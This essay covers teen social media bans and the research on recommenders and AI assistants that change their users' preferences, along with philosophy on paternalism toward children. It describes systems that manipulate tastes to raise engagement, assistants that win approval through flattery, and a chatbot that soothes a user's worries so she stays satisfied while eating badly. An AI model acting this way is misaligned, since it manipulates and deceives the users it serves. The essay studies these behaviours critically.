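Economists have looked among Australian teenagers for a threshold like the one in the invented group of five friends, where three families had to leave together. About one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied with the ban, according to *Why Bans Fail* (BFI, 2026), a research brief from the University of Chicago. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that teenagers said they would comply only if two in three of their peers did, and that they thought of those who complied as less popular. Two months later, compliance had fallen to about 5%.

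That is what the table of five friends predicts when too few leave. The two-in-three figure comes from what teenagers said they would do, and they might behave differently if their friends really left. In the eSafety survey, fewer children believed that everyone else was on social media, which gives some reason to expect more of them to leave. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allow also fell, from 23% to 17%. But children's beliefs about what others do won't last long if they're wrong. If a girl thinks her classmates have left Snapchat and then finds most of them still there, she'll probably go back.

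Stronger enforcement could raise compliance above the threshold even if teenagers don't persuade one another. The Australian government has announced a bill that would double the maximum penalty to the equivalent of nearly $70 million and give the regulator more power to demand information, according to NPR's *Study finds Australia’s social media ban for children has barely affected access*. Later results may therefore differ. eSafety scheduled another survey for June and July, but news coverage in late October, such as EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026), still used the three-month figures. Both eSafety and the Newcastle team planned a 12-month survey for the end of 2026.

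Even a well-enforced law would take years to judge. So far researchers have mostly studied teenagers who lost access they already had, whereas the case for delay is about children who have never had it. Barnes and colleagues suspect that children who haven't yet joined would benefit most, and think the full effects may not show for a decade. The youngest children in eSafety's sample were 10 when the study began and will be about 12 at the last planned survey, in late 2027, just before the years in which a delay is supposed to help them most.

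## What a system optimises when its user's preferences change

Making a girl wait until 16 to use a video feed doesn't change how the feed chooses what she sees. Whatever age she joins, an engineer has to decide what the ranking score should measure. If her preferences are still changing, the score could measure what she wants today, what she will want in two years, or what she would have wanted if she had never installed the app.

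Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) expressed this choice as a mathematical problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step, the system takes an action a, which moves the world from state s to a new state s′. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), assigns each step a number, and the system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected total. The reward function is fixed in this standard model, which amounts to assuming that the user's preferences never change.

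Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a variable θ (theta) for everything about the user that affects her judgments, including her tastes, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the state:

probability of the next state and the next θ = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A guitar lesson in the feed may therefore change both what a girl does this evening and how much she likes guitar. Engineers could treat θ as part of the state, but they would still have to choose which reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by the standards of every possible version of the user.

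### Guitar practice or short clips

Suppose a 14-year-old girl values a year of guitar practice at 5 and a year of watching short clips at 4. A year of clips would change these values to 1 for guitar and 9 for clips, because practice would come to feel slow. A year of guitar would change them to 7 for guitar and 3 for clips. A second year of the same activity would not change them further. A system recommends one activity for each of two years, and she follows its advice.

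An engineer could score the two years in three simple ways. The initial rule uses the user's values at the start, the real-time rule uses her values as each year begins, and the final rule uses her values at the end.

| Rule | Two years of guitar | Two years of clips | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Guitar |
| Real-time | 5 + 7 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 | Clips |
| Final | 7 + 7 = 14 | 9 + 9 = 18 | Clips |

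None of these rules ranks one year of each first. If the system recommends clips and somebody asks the girl at 16 whether it chose well, she will sincerely say yes. But she would also say yes after two years of guitar, since by a guitarist's values guitar scores 14 and clips score 6. A satisfaction survey at the end would therefore be favourable for either path.

Many readers will feel that guitar is the right answer, but not because of the numbers. If the activity that grows from 4 to 9 were astronomy and the other were a card game, most people would probably choose astronomy. Carroll and colleagues make this point with an example in which a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They show that the same mathematics also fits a story in which the influence looks desirable.

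The initial rule ignores every change in what the girl values, so it resists manipulation but also blocks growth. It seems the safest of the three because a system gains nothing under it by giving her a taste for clips. But suppose guitar starts at 3 and rises to 8 after a year of practice, with everything else as before. The initial rule gives clips 8 points and guitar 6, so the system never recommends guitar, however much she would have come to love it. This matters a great deal at 14, because the first months of guitar mostly make her fingers sore and she may not enjoy it until later.

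The other two rules also choose clips here, by 13 to 11 and 18 to 16, but only because her taste for clips grows so much. If that taste stayed at 4, both rules would favour guitar, while the initial rule would still reject it.

A system that scores by its user's initial values may still change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. Such a system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though every further step is worth −10 by his new values. A 14-year-old who desperately wants to become a professional gymnast could be in the same position.

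### Which rules existing training methods resemble

Training methods come close to these rules in practice, although no company codes the rules explicitly. Carroll and colleagues match the methods to the rules roughly as follows.

| Training method | Closest rule | Main risk for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender that maximises engagement over weeks or months | Real-time | It steers her towards tastes that produce more engagement |
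| Recommender that maximises the next click | Myopic: the real-time rule, one step at a time | It shows clickbait |
| Assistant trained on people's ratings of finished answers | Final, and often myopic too | It wins approval by flattery |
| Assistant trained over long conversations against a fixed reward model | Initial | It holds her to what she wanted at the start |

Human ratings match the final rule because a rater judges an answer after reading it. An answer that changes the rater's mind in its own favour therefore earns a high score. It may do so by teaching the rater something, but it can also do so by flattering them, sounding confident or leaving out awkward facts. The assistant can then carry habits that won over paid raters in training into its conversations with a teenager.

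To illustrate the initial rule, Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developer first learns what a user, Charlie, approves of and then trains the chatbot to maximise that approval over many conversations. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Updating the reward model may not help, because by then Charlie may ask for more of that encouragement.

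### The incentive to make users easier to satisfy

A recommender that plans ahead can increase engagement by changing its users' tastes, if some tastes produce more engagement than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why tastes might differ in this way. A platform may have far more videos for one taste than for another, and people with a strong taste for one kind of video may engage more than people with mild tastes.

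In the guitar example, the system scores 9 points a year with a girl who loves clips and 7 with a girl who loves guitar. Guitar wins 5 to 4 over one year, but under the real-time rule clips win 85 to 68 over ten. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified case in which the user has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return from the second to the first. If the change to the second set raises the average reward per step, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always cause it. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because training only has to reinforce the choice of videos that lead to more watching later.

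An assistant can face the same incentive. In another of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. If the developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health so that she is truly satisfied while still eating badly, because that is easier than getting her to eat vegetables.

The incentive is strongest where preferences change easily. A man of 45 might start with the same values as the girl, 5 for guitar and 4 for clips, but have mostly settled tastes. A year of clips would change his values only to 4 for guitar and 5 for clips, and a year of guitar would leave them unchanged. Clips would then score 4 in the first year and 5 in every later year, while guitar would score 5 every year, so changing his preferences would never raise the total score. A system that applied the same rule to both users would therefore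 try to change the girl's preferences but not the man's.

All this shows what a system would gain by influencing its users, but not how often real systems do it. The 2022 paper notes that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence real systems have on preferences. The long-term studies of social media and mental health didn't measure it either.

### Rules that limit influence

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all. Several of the others start from what would have happened without the system, a baseline they call inaction.

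One rule scores each step by the values the user would have had by then if the system had done nothing. If a friend would have got the girl playing guitar anyway, so that guitar had risen from 3 to 8 and clips had fallen to 3 by the second year, guitar wins by 11 to 7. If her friends would instead have got her hooked on clips, clips win by 13 to 4. The rule allows only for growth that her surroundings would have produced, so it doesn't recommend guitar to a girl with no musical friends, who might gain most from a good recommendation.

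Another rule lets the system maximise real-time reward, provided that the user's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. This prevents manipulation but also most teaching.

The most careful proposal, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, takes account of every version of the user that could come about. A policy qualifies only if each of these versions would rate it at least as highly as inaction. The system then picks a qualifying policy to which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another.

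Suppose that without a recommender, the girl who starts at 5 and 4 would split her time evenly and keep those values. More guitar would score lower under the values she would have if she loved clips, and more clips would score lower under both her current values and those she would have if she loved guitar, so the only policy that qualifies is to leave the balance alone. She will come to love clips only if something changes her, but the values she would then have still count against guitar.

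This caution makes more sense for adults with settled lives than for a 14-year-old, who will change a great deal whatever the system does. Inaction is also hard to define for her, because if she and her friends have had feeds since they were 10, nobody knows what she would have liked without one.

The remaining rule is to choose one set of values as the right one and score everything by it. Carroll and colleagues call this a privileged reward, and YouTube has adopted something close to it for teenagers. In January 2026 it announced principles for judging the quality of videos for teens, which it developed with a youth advisory committee and a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its recommender promotes videos that meet them, such as those from Khan Academy and TED-Ed. According to its *Best practices for teen content*, YouTube also reduces repeated recommendations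 of low-quality content.

This approach can recommend a guitar lesson to a girl who doesn't yet care for guitar, which the initial rule can't do. But it partly replaces her ideas of quality with those of adults. A prank clip she laughs about with her friends at lunch may benefit her more than a lecture she skips.

### Penalising preference shifts

The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues proposes a compromise, in which a recommender still pursues engagement but pays a penalty for moving users too far. In simplified form, the score has three equal parts:

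score = value by her actual preferences + value by her initial preferences + value by her "natural" preferences

They define natural preferences as those she would develop with a feed that chose items at random. Suppose that in the guitar example a random feed would leave her values where they began. If guitar starts at 5 and clips at 4, guitar scores 12 + 10 + 10 = 32 and clips score 13 + 8 + 8 = 29, so the penalty changes the recommendation from clips to guitar. If guitar starts at 3 instead, it scores 11 + 6 + 6 = 23 and the system still recommends clips. The penalty therefore protects interests she already has but does little to help her discover new ones.

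Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. They compared recommenders that planned only one step ahead with others trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to plan for the long term.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
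| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences so that their choices were easier to predict. Judged by their original values, what they ended up choosing was worth about nothing. The penalty largely prevented this shift but cut the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would matter to a company that sells advertising.

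A platform can't observe its users' preferences, so it would also have to estimate how they change. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from records of what simulated users saw and chose. A penalised recommender trained on this model did almost as well on the combined score as one trained on the simulated users, 15.5 against 16.1. But the researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender could score higher by influencing users, and they assumed a rule for how tastes change. Real teenagers' tastes may not follow that rule, and a platform would probably have to give some teenagers a random feed to learn how their tastes develop with it.

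### Ranking by what users say they want

A simpler remedy is to ask people what they would ideally want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one recommender on the actual preferences and another on the ideal ones, then tested both in an experiment with 6,488 new participants. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles.

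| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The girl who values guitar at 3 may still wish she were someone who plays, so a feed built on her ideals could offer her the lesson that the initial rule excludes. However, each participant read only one recommended article, so the experiment measured how people felt a few minutes later, not whether they would keep using such a feed for a year.

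*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for each of 806 adult users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The tweets Twitter selected were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, but users were only slightly more likely to say they wanted to see tweets like these (0.06). Among political tweets, users preferred the chronological ones.

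Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted to see. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. That might suit an adult who has considered the other side and rejected it, but a 15-year-old would see less of one side before she had made up her mind about politics.

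Younger users also say they want something different from what an engagement feed gives them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults arranged for themselves with a feed ranked to maximise engagement. The young adults' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than a random order did.

Turning a person's wishes into a good feed is hard. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a test of feeds based on interviews about what participants wanted. Overall, people liked these feeds no better than ones they had specified by hand, but they reacted more strongly, both positively and negatively. A teenager who can't yet say what she likes would presumably find such an interview harder.

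Platforms have begun to use surveys at scale. Meta asks some Facebook users, while they watch short videos, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that only 48.3% of the matches found by its earlier methods of identifying users' true interests were correct. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, according to Meta's figures in Lakhani (2026), *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement*. But the survey question is about interests a user already has, so predicting her answer more accurately brings the feed closer to what she wants now, and not necessarily to an interest she is developing.

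*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, concludes that surveys and similar signals have much unrealised potential. The participants blamed technical barriers such as too little data and complicated trade-offs.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field test of alternative rankings, which didn't use stated preferences. The researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 American adults saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned each person to the normal feed or to one of five others, which added news, for example, or favoured posts likely to appeal to both Democrats and Republicans.

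Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Well-being didn't change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. A company can therefore change its ranking objective without losing much use, at least on desktop computers, but the benefit was small. Since these were adults in an election year, the test provides little evidence of how a different feed would affect the tastes of a 14-year-old over several years.

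### Short planning horizons and non-personalised feeds

If long-term planning gives a recommender an incentive to change its users, engineers could limit it to optimising the next step. Carroll and colleagues find that this removes some incentives and creates others. A system that optimises only the next step can't learn a strategy that influences users over many steps, and it ignores later rewards. But it also ignores later harms, such as users trusting the feed less a month after clickbait gets their clicks. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem.

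A system with a short horizon can still change people's tastes by accident. In the 2022 simulation, the recommender that looked one step ahead pushed users in the same direction as the long-term one, but less far.

Short horizons are also bad for tastes that take years to develop, because platforms usually test changes for only weeks or months. A three-month test would show that the girl prefers clips to guitar, and the platform would stop showing her guitar. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Knight, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which people come to like an unfamiliar style of music after hearing it several times and tire of it if they hear it too often. In this model, a recommender that makes some mistakes, but not too many, can serve listeners better than a perfectly accurate one, because the mistakes introduce them to music they wouldn't have chosen.

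Knight also describes how a platform can predict its listeners' preferences very well and still serve them badly, if it treats engagement as a fixed fact about them and overlooks how its own recommendations shaped their tastes. The model correctly predicted that the girl who watched clips for a year would prefer clips, but its recommendations had helped form that preference.

An unpersonalised feed, such as a chronological one, can't steer one girl in particular. In Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent less time on the platform with such a feed than with the engagement-based one. However, researchers working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes.

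A chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts a recommender showed them earlier. A girl who switches to a chronological feed at 16 will still see posts from accounts she found through recommendations at 14.

### Standards and limits instead of a single score

All these remedies still have the system maximise some measure of what the user prefers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject this aim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences aren't the most basic thing for a system to serve. Since preferences also change and vary with the situation, they propose judging an AI system by the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant. They think everyone with a stake in the system should help to agree on these standards.

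This works well for the history essay. A good tutor doesn't write a student's essay just because the student asks at 8:45 p.m., and we can know that without predicting what she will prefer at 20. The standards for a feed are less clear, because a recommender could reasonably act like a good guitar teacher, who gets a pupil through the dull first months, or like a good librarian, who helps her find whatever she came for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also leave open how much say a 14-year-old should have in negotiating the standards, and what happens if she and her parents want the assistant to play different roles.

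Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep the mathematics but add limits. They object that ParetoUD would often tell a system to do nothing, and they regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable. In their model a person has several layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and values. A system should try to improve her well-being within five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

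- It shouldn't increase conflict between her layers of preference beyond a set amount.
- She should be able to endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- It shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast compared with a baseline.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

In the guitar example, the test of looking back doesn't separate the two paths, because the girl endorses whichever one she took. A limit on change can separate them, but the result depends on her starting values and how far they move. If engineers add up the changes in both values, a year of clips moves the girl who starts at 5 and 4 by 4 + 5 = 9 points, and a year of guitar moves her by 2 + 1 = 3. A limit of 5 points a year then permits guitar and rules out clips. But if guitar starts at 3 and rises to 8, a year of practice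 moves her by 6 points and exceeds the same limit.

Those figures assume that the baseline is a girl who doesn't change. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor instead. If a good guitar teacher would also have taken her from 3 to 8, the system's extra influence is zero and the system may go ahead. They leave open the choice of baseline, the size of the limits and how to measure the layers. An engineer could choose the baseline that gives the answer they want, and a user whose preferences are still forming has no settled earlier self to check that choice against.

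The constraint on factual beliefs needs no such baseline, so it is easier to apply to a teenager. It rules out flattery that leads a girl to misjudge her essays, regardless of what she will want at 20. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students' educational preferences can rest on false beliefs, and that correcting those beliefs changes what the students want.

Keeping options open seems to be the constraint best suited to preferences that are still forming. A feed could still show a girl an occasional guitar lesson after she skipped the last three, and not treat one bad week as conclusive. But occasional lessons won't take her from 3 to 8. That takes a year of practice, which leaves less time for everything else. Whether her later love of the guitar would justify pushing her through that year is a moral question that can't be settled with any of these formulas.

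## When a later interest may outweigh a present wish

Many parents make a reluctant 14-year-old practise an instrument, and few people object. A man who locked away his wife's phone until she had practised her scales would be a bully, even if she played better for it. Anyone who wants to put a teenager's developing interests ahead of her present wish has to explain why the two cases differ, and how much of that difference remains at 16.

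Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, rejected criminal laws whose only purpose is to stop adults from harming themselves by choices that are voluntary enough. Feinberg defended a different principle for children in a 1980 essay that philosophers still argue about.

### The right to an open future

Feinberg noticed that people can violate some rights before their holder is able to use them. A two-month-old can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to do so later. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust" and summed them up as the child's right to an open future. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2014), reconstructs the argument in five steps:

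1. Adults' autonomy rights protect certain choices, such as what to believe and what work to do.
2. Nobody else may make a protected choice for a person without a very strong justification.
3. Children who grow into autonomous adults will have these rights.
4. Without such a justification, it will therefore be wrong for others to make those choices for them then.
5. Without such a justification, it is therefore wrong for others to make those choices for them now.

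Millum thinks the argument fails between steps 4 and 5. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If a man agrees today to lend his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A small child has made no autonomous decision to respect. The example of the legs is also misleading, because the baby already has a right not to be maimed, and because she loses the capacity to walk, not just some of the places she might have walked to.

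The argument also leads to implausible conclusions if it requires parents to keep open as many options as possible, as Feinberg sometimes suggested. Millum imagines a mother who takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons. She closes off some of his options, but it is hard to believe that she violates his rights. Millum finds it plausible that children are owed a reasonable range of skills and options, but says Feinberg gives no method for working out which ones. *No right to an open future* (2025) makes the same complaint about later uses of the idea and recommends discussing the child's interests directly.

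In *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), Claudia Mills questions whether anyone can keep a child's future open and whether doing so would be desirable, as Murdoch reports in *Re-defining an Open Future* (2014). No upbringing is neutral, since a house full of music and a house without any each make some lives more likely. Keeping many options open also means losing others. A girl who tries ten instruments for a year each won't be good enough on any of them to join an orchestra. She could join if she spent those ten years on the violin, but she would have to give up the other nine instruments.

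Murdoch replies that Feinberg never asked for neutrality. He expected parents to pass on their values, and he thought a child helps shape her own character from the start, and does so more as she grows. Parents go wrong when their influence takes away her freedom to choose a different life as an adult. Feinberg's test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. He thought the court had paid too little attention to the children's interest in choosing their own work.

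In *Featured Philosop-her*, Ebels-Duggan points out that Amish parents also want their children to live by values they accept as their own, so critics have to explain what it means to lack access to other options. The same question arises for a girl whose feed shows her only dieting videos. She can search for chess, but it may never occur to her to do so.

Feinberg's argument helps less with preferences than with options. Adults have no general right against having their tastes changed, so, as Millum observes, children can't hold such a right in trust. Some ways of changing tastes are still wrong. A doctor may put a man off whisky by explaining the cancer risk but may not hypnotise him without his consent, and Millum has doubts about car salesmen who use hidden techniques to trigger automatic responses. By this standard, a feed that shows a girl a guitar lesson influences her much as a friend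 would, but one that times the lesson for when she is least able to refuse is more like the salesman, even if guitar is good for her.

### A person who is not yet herself

In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Tamar Schapiro, a philosopher then at Stanford, asks why adults have authority over children. She thinks the usual answer, that children choose badly, is too weak, because an adult may refuse life-saving treatment even when refusing is foolish. If bad judgment were the whole problem, children would need only good advisers, whose advice they could ignore.

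Schapiro's own answer is that a child's choices aren't yet fully hers. She compares childhood with severe depression. If a depressed woman set out to quit a job she normally enjoys, her friends might feel entitled to stop her because her illness has left her no longer herself. A child, Schapiro argues, is "not yet herself". She has impulses and firm opinions but is still forming the standpoint from which she will decide which of them to act on. Adults should therefore listen to her views but needn't treat them as final. A father may let his two-year-old choose her pyjamas but rule out the thin ones on a cold night, though his wife would object if he limited her choice in the same way.

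Schapiro sets limits on this authority. Adults who overrule a child's impulses replace one outside force with another, so they have to do better than the impulses would. They must protect the child's interests, help her learn to govern herself and, as far as possible, give reasons she could one day adopt as her own. For a rule against videos after eleven on school nights, "you need the sleep" is such a reason, unlike "because I say so." A feed that learns a girl's impulses and shows her content to match has no such authority, because it strengthens the impulses that adults are supposed to help her get free of.

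Schapiro leaves open how the argument applies to a 16-year-old. In *What is a child?* (1999) she suggested that children gain authority over their lives one area at a time. By 2003 she thought that whether adults may decide which freedoms to grant someone depends on whether that person is a child, and that each particular decision then depends on the child's skill, such as whether a boy is likely to crash the car.

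The earlier view suits a 16-year-old better. A girl who has played the violin for ten years may have a settled standpoint on music but none on religion, and in calm conditions she reasons about as well as an adult. Many 40-year-olds have no settled standpoint on either. *What is a child*, from PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, raises a similar doubt about whether the development of this kind of self-government matches ordinary judgments of who is a child.

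She also needs practice. According to PLATO's summary of Schapiro's account, children develop their own voice partly by trying on different selves in play. A teenager who is an atheist in March and a Buddhist in May may be doing much the same. LaFollette argues in *Circumscribed Autonomy* that children become autonomous partly because adults treat them in some respects as if they already were.

### Choices that change the chooser

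The philosopher L. A. Paul studies how people choose whether to have experiences that teach them something they can't learn any other way and also change what they care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. An adult or teenager deciding whether to have such an experience can't know beforehand what it will be like. It also isn't clear whether she should judge it by her present preferences or by the ones it will give her. For a teenager, losing her faith or becoming good enough to play in a quartet could be such an experience. Her parents can tell her what it was like for them, but it may be different for her.

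In the draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band but now cares only about physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place. It isn't obvious how much her years of wanting to be a musician should count in her decision.

Pettigrew proposes that a person choose on behalf of all her selves, past, present and future, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. The 16-year-old violinist who wants to give up could compare two lives like this, with invented values out of 10.

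| Self | Value of the life in which she carries on | Value of the life in which she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 8 | 2 |
| Present | 4 | 6 |
| The future self in that life | 9 | 7 |

She gives each self a weight, multiplies each self's score for an option by that weight, and adds the results. If her past self gets 0.1, her present self 0.5 and her future self 0.4, the total for carrying on is 0.8 + 2.0 + 3.6 = 6.4 and the total for giving up is 0.2 + 3.0 + 2.8 = 6.0. If she instead gives her present self 0.7 and her future self 0.2, giving up has the higher total, 5.8 to 5.4.

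The answer therefore depends on the weights, and a mother who wants her daughter to carry on will prefer the first set. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, largely lets the person set the weights herself. She must give each self some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, and she may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices she benefits from. She may also give less to a future self in whom she doesn't recognise herself.

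Many teenagers won't have decided how much weight to give their future preferences against their present ones. Pettigrew thinks an outsider may still nudge them if there is strong evidence of how they would set those weights. Without that evidence, a government that nudges them would be shaping its citizens' goals, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He has the same worry about anyone with "very significant power over my life". A platform that chooses what a teenager watches for hours a day fits that description fairly well.

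The method also gives strong feelings a great deal of influence. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but if he adopted a child he would come to value being a parent at 128. Even if his present values get three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 38 to 12, because (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38. If an AI companion could make a lonely boy just as devoted to it, the same calculation would count in favour of introducing him to it. Devotion to software isn't morally abhorrent, so Pettigrew's exception doesn't apply, and some other rule is needed to exclude enthusiasm that a product has manufactured.

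### "You'll thank me one day"

Parents often defend an unpopular decision by saying that the child will be glad of it later. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term "nudge", proposed a careful version of this argument for public policy. A nudge changes how people see their options without removing any, as when a cafeteria lists the salad first. They consider a nudge legitimate if the people nudged would afterwards judge themselves better off, given enough time and information and no lapses of reasoning.

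Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that the nudge may cause the approval. The man in Pettigrew's example will be glad that someone pushed him into adopting, because adopting will have changed what he wants. Likewise, the 14-year-old choosing between guitar and clips would approve of whichever she had spent two years on.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, described a related process in the 1980s using the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He called the result an adaptive preference, a want that has shrunk to fit what is available without the person noticing. A girl whose parents never let her near an orchestra may sincerely say that music bores her, but her contentment is not evidence that they left her unharmed. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less.

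Pettigrew also has a counterexample to the safer-seeming rule of asking for approval both before and after. A woman values being a parent at 128 and being child-free at 120. If she becomes a parent, she will value the two lives at only 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, but she ends up with a life she values at 12 when she could have stayed child-free and had one she valued at 120. Similarly, a teenager could prefer a feed to reading both before and after a year of heavy use, even though the feed has left her enjoying both much less.

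Later approval of an intervention is better evidence in its favour when the intervention did little to produce that approval. A girl who regrets at breakfast that she stayed up scrolling already wanted to avoid it the previous afternoon. Approval of schoolwork is harder to interpret, because lessons that teach a student to write may also teach her to value writing. But they also make her better able to criticise them, and she can use what she learned to argue against compulsory essays. By contrast, months of flattery from a chatbot would make her less able to judge the chatbot.

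Pettigrew notes that many liberals ask whether a person endorses her goals after reflecting on how she came to have them. A teenager can apply this test to goals her parents shaped, because she knows their methods well. She can apply it to goals a feed shaped only if the company tells her what it was trying to achieve and what it left out.

### Best interests, being heard and competence

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child turns some of these ideas into duties. Under Article 3, a child's best interests must be "a primary consideration" in actions that concern her, so they carry great weight, but other considerations can sometimes outweigh them. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them on matters that affect her, and adults must give those views due weight according to her age and maturity. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' guidance,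 provided it fits the child's evolving capacities.

Hearing what a child wants is different from letting the child decide, and it matters even when adults have good intentions. In the *Yoder* case, 15-year-old Frieda Yoder testified that she herself objected to high school on religious grounds. Justice William Douglas accepted the ruling for her family but dissented on the other two families because nobody had established what their children wanted.

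English law has a test for when a child can consent to medical treatment without a parent. Victoria Gillick wanted an assurance that no doctor would give her daughters under 16 contraceptive advice or treatment without her consent, but the House of Lords ruled against her in 1985. Lord Scarman wrote that a parent's right to decide about treatment ends when the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to understand fully what is proposed. Competence depends on the decision, so a 15-year-old might be able to consent to the pill but not to heart surgery.

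The Gillick test covers medical treatment and doesn't bind app designers, but it suggests that they could usefully ask what a young user would have to understand to make a particular choice. This works less well for feeds. A doctor or an AI assistant can ask her what she has considered, but a feed records only her swipes. Even if she understands the harm, that may not help her stop.

The courts have been more cautious about letting minors refuse treatment. In 1992 the Court of Appeal held that a court could override a 16-year-old's refusal of treatment for anorexia, even if she was competent. Her refusal risked severe and permanent harm, which is rarely true of choices about an essay or a feed.

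### Four wishes

The table compares four things a 16-year-old might want.

| Wish | Can she undo it? | Can she judge it well? | Effect on her later options | What the provider gains by agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished essay | One essay, yes; two years of missed practice, with difficulty | Less well 15 minutes before the deadline | Narrows them if it becomes a habit | A satisfied user who comes back |
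| A feed at midnight | She can stop tomorrow but can't recover tonight's sleep | She understands the cost but struggles to act on it | Small for one night | More advertising |
| A private question her parents would dislike | She can change her mind, but they can't unread it | Often well | Widens them | Her trust, and longer conversations |
| Giving up the violin | Partly, though skill fades | Well, if she is calm | Closes some and frees time for others | Perhaps more hours online |

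When a student asks for an essay, an assistant that declines to write it but offers to work through the argument with her interferes less than it seems to, because it withholds a favour but leaves her free to write whatever she likes. Her teacher's interests also count, because he will grade the essay as her own work. Both points support teaching by default. They don't justify writing a deliberately poor essay to teach her a lesson, because that would deceive her, and Schapiro counts deception among the ways of taking a choice away from someone. The case for declining is weaker if she already writes well and wants a model answer to compare with her own, and it mostly disappears if she needs a polite email to the dentist.

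The user watching her feed at midnight is the easiest case for interference, because she also wants to stop. If she set a lock herself, the system can keep it on until morning. If she didn't, a default pause that she can lift after ten minutes is a small imposition with a real benefit. A block that she can't lift needs better evidence of harm, and it would be a mistake if she were comforting a friend. The company earns more the longer she watches, so its assurance that she freely chose to continue is weak evidence.

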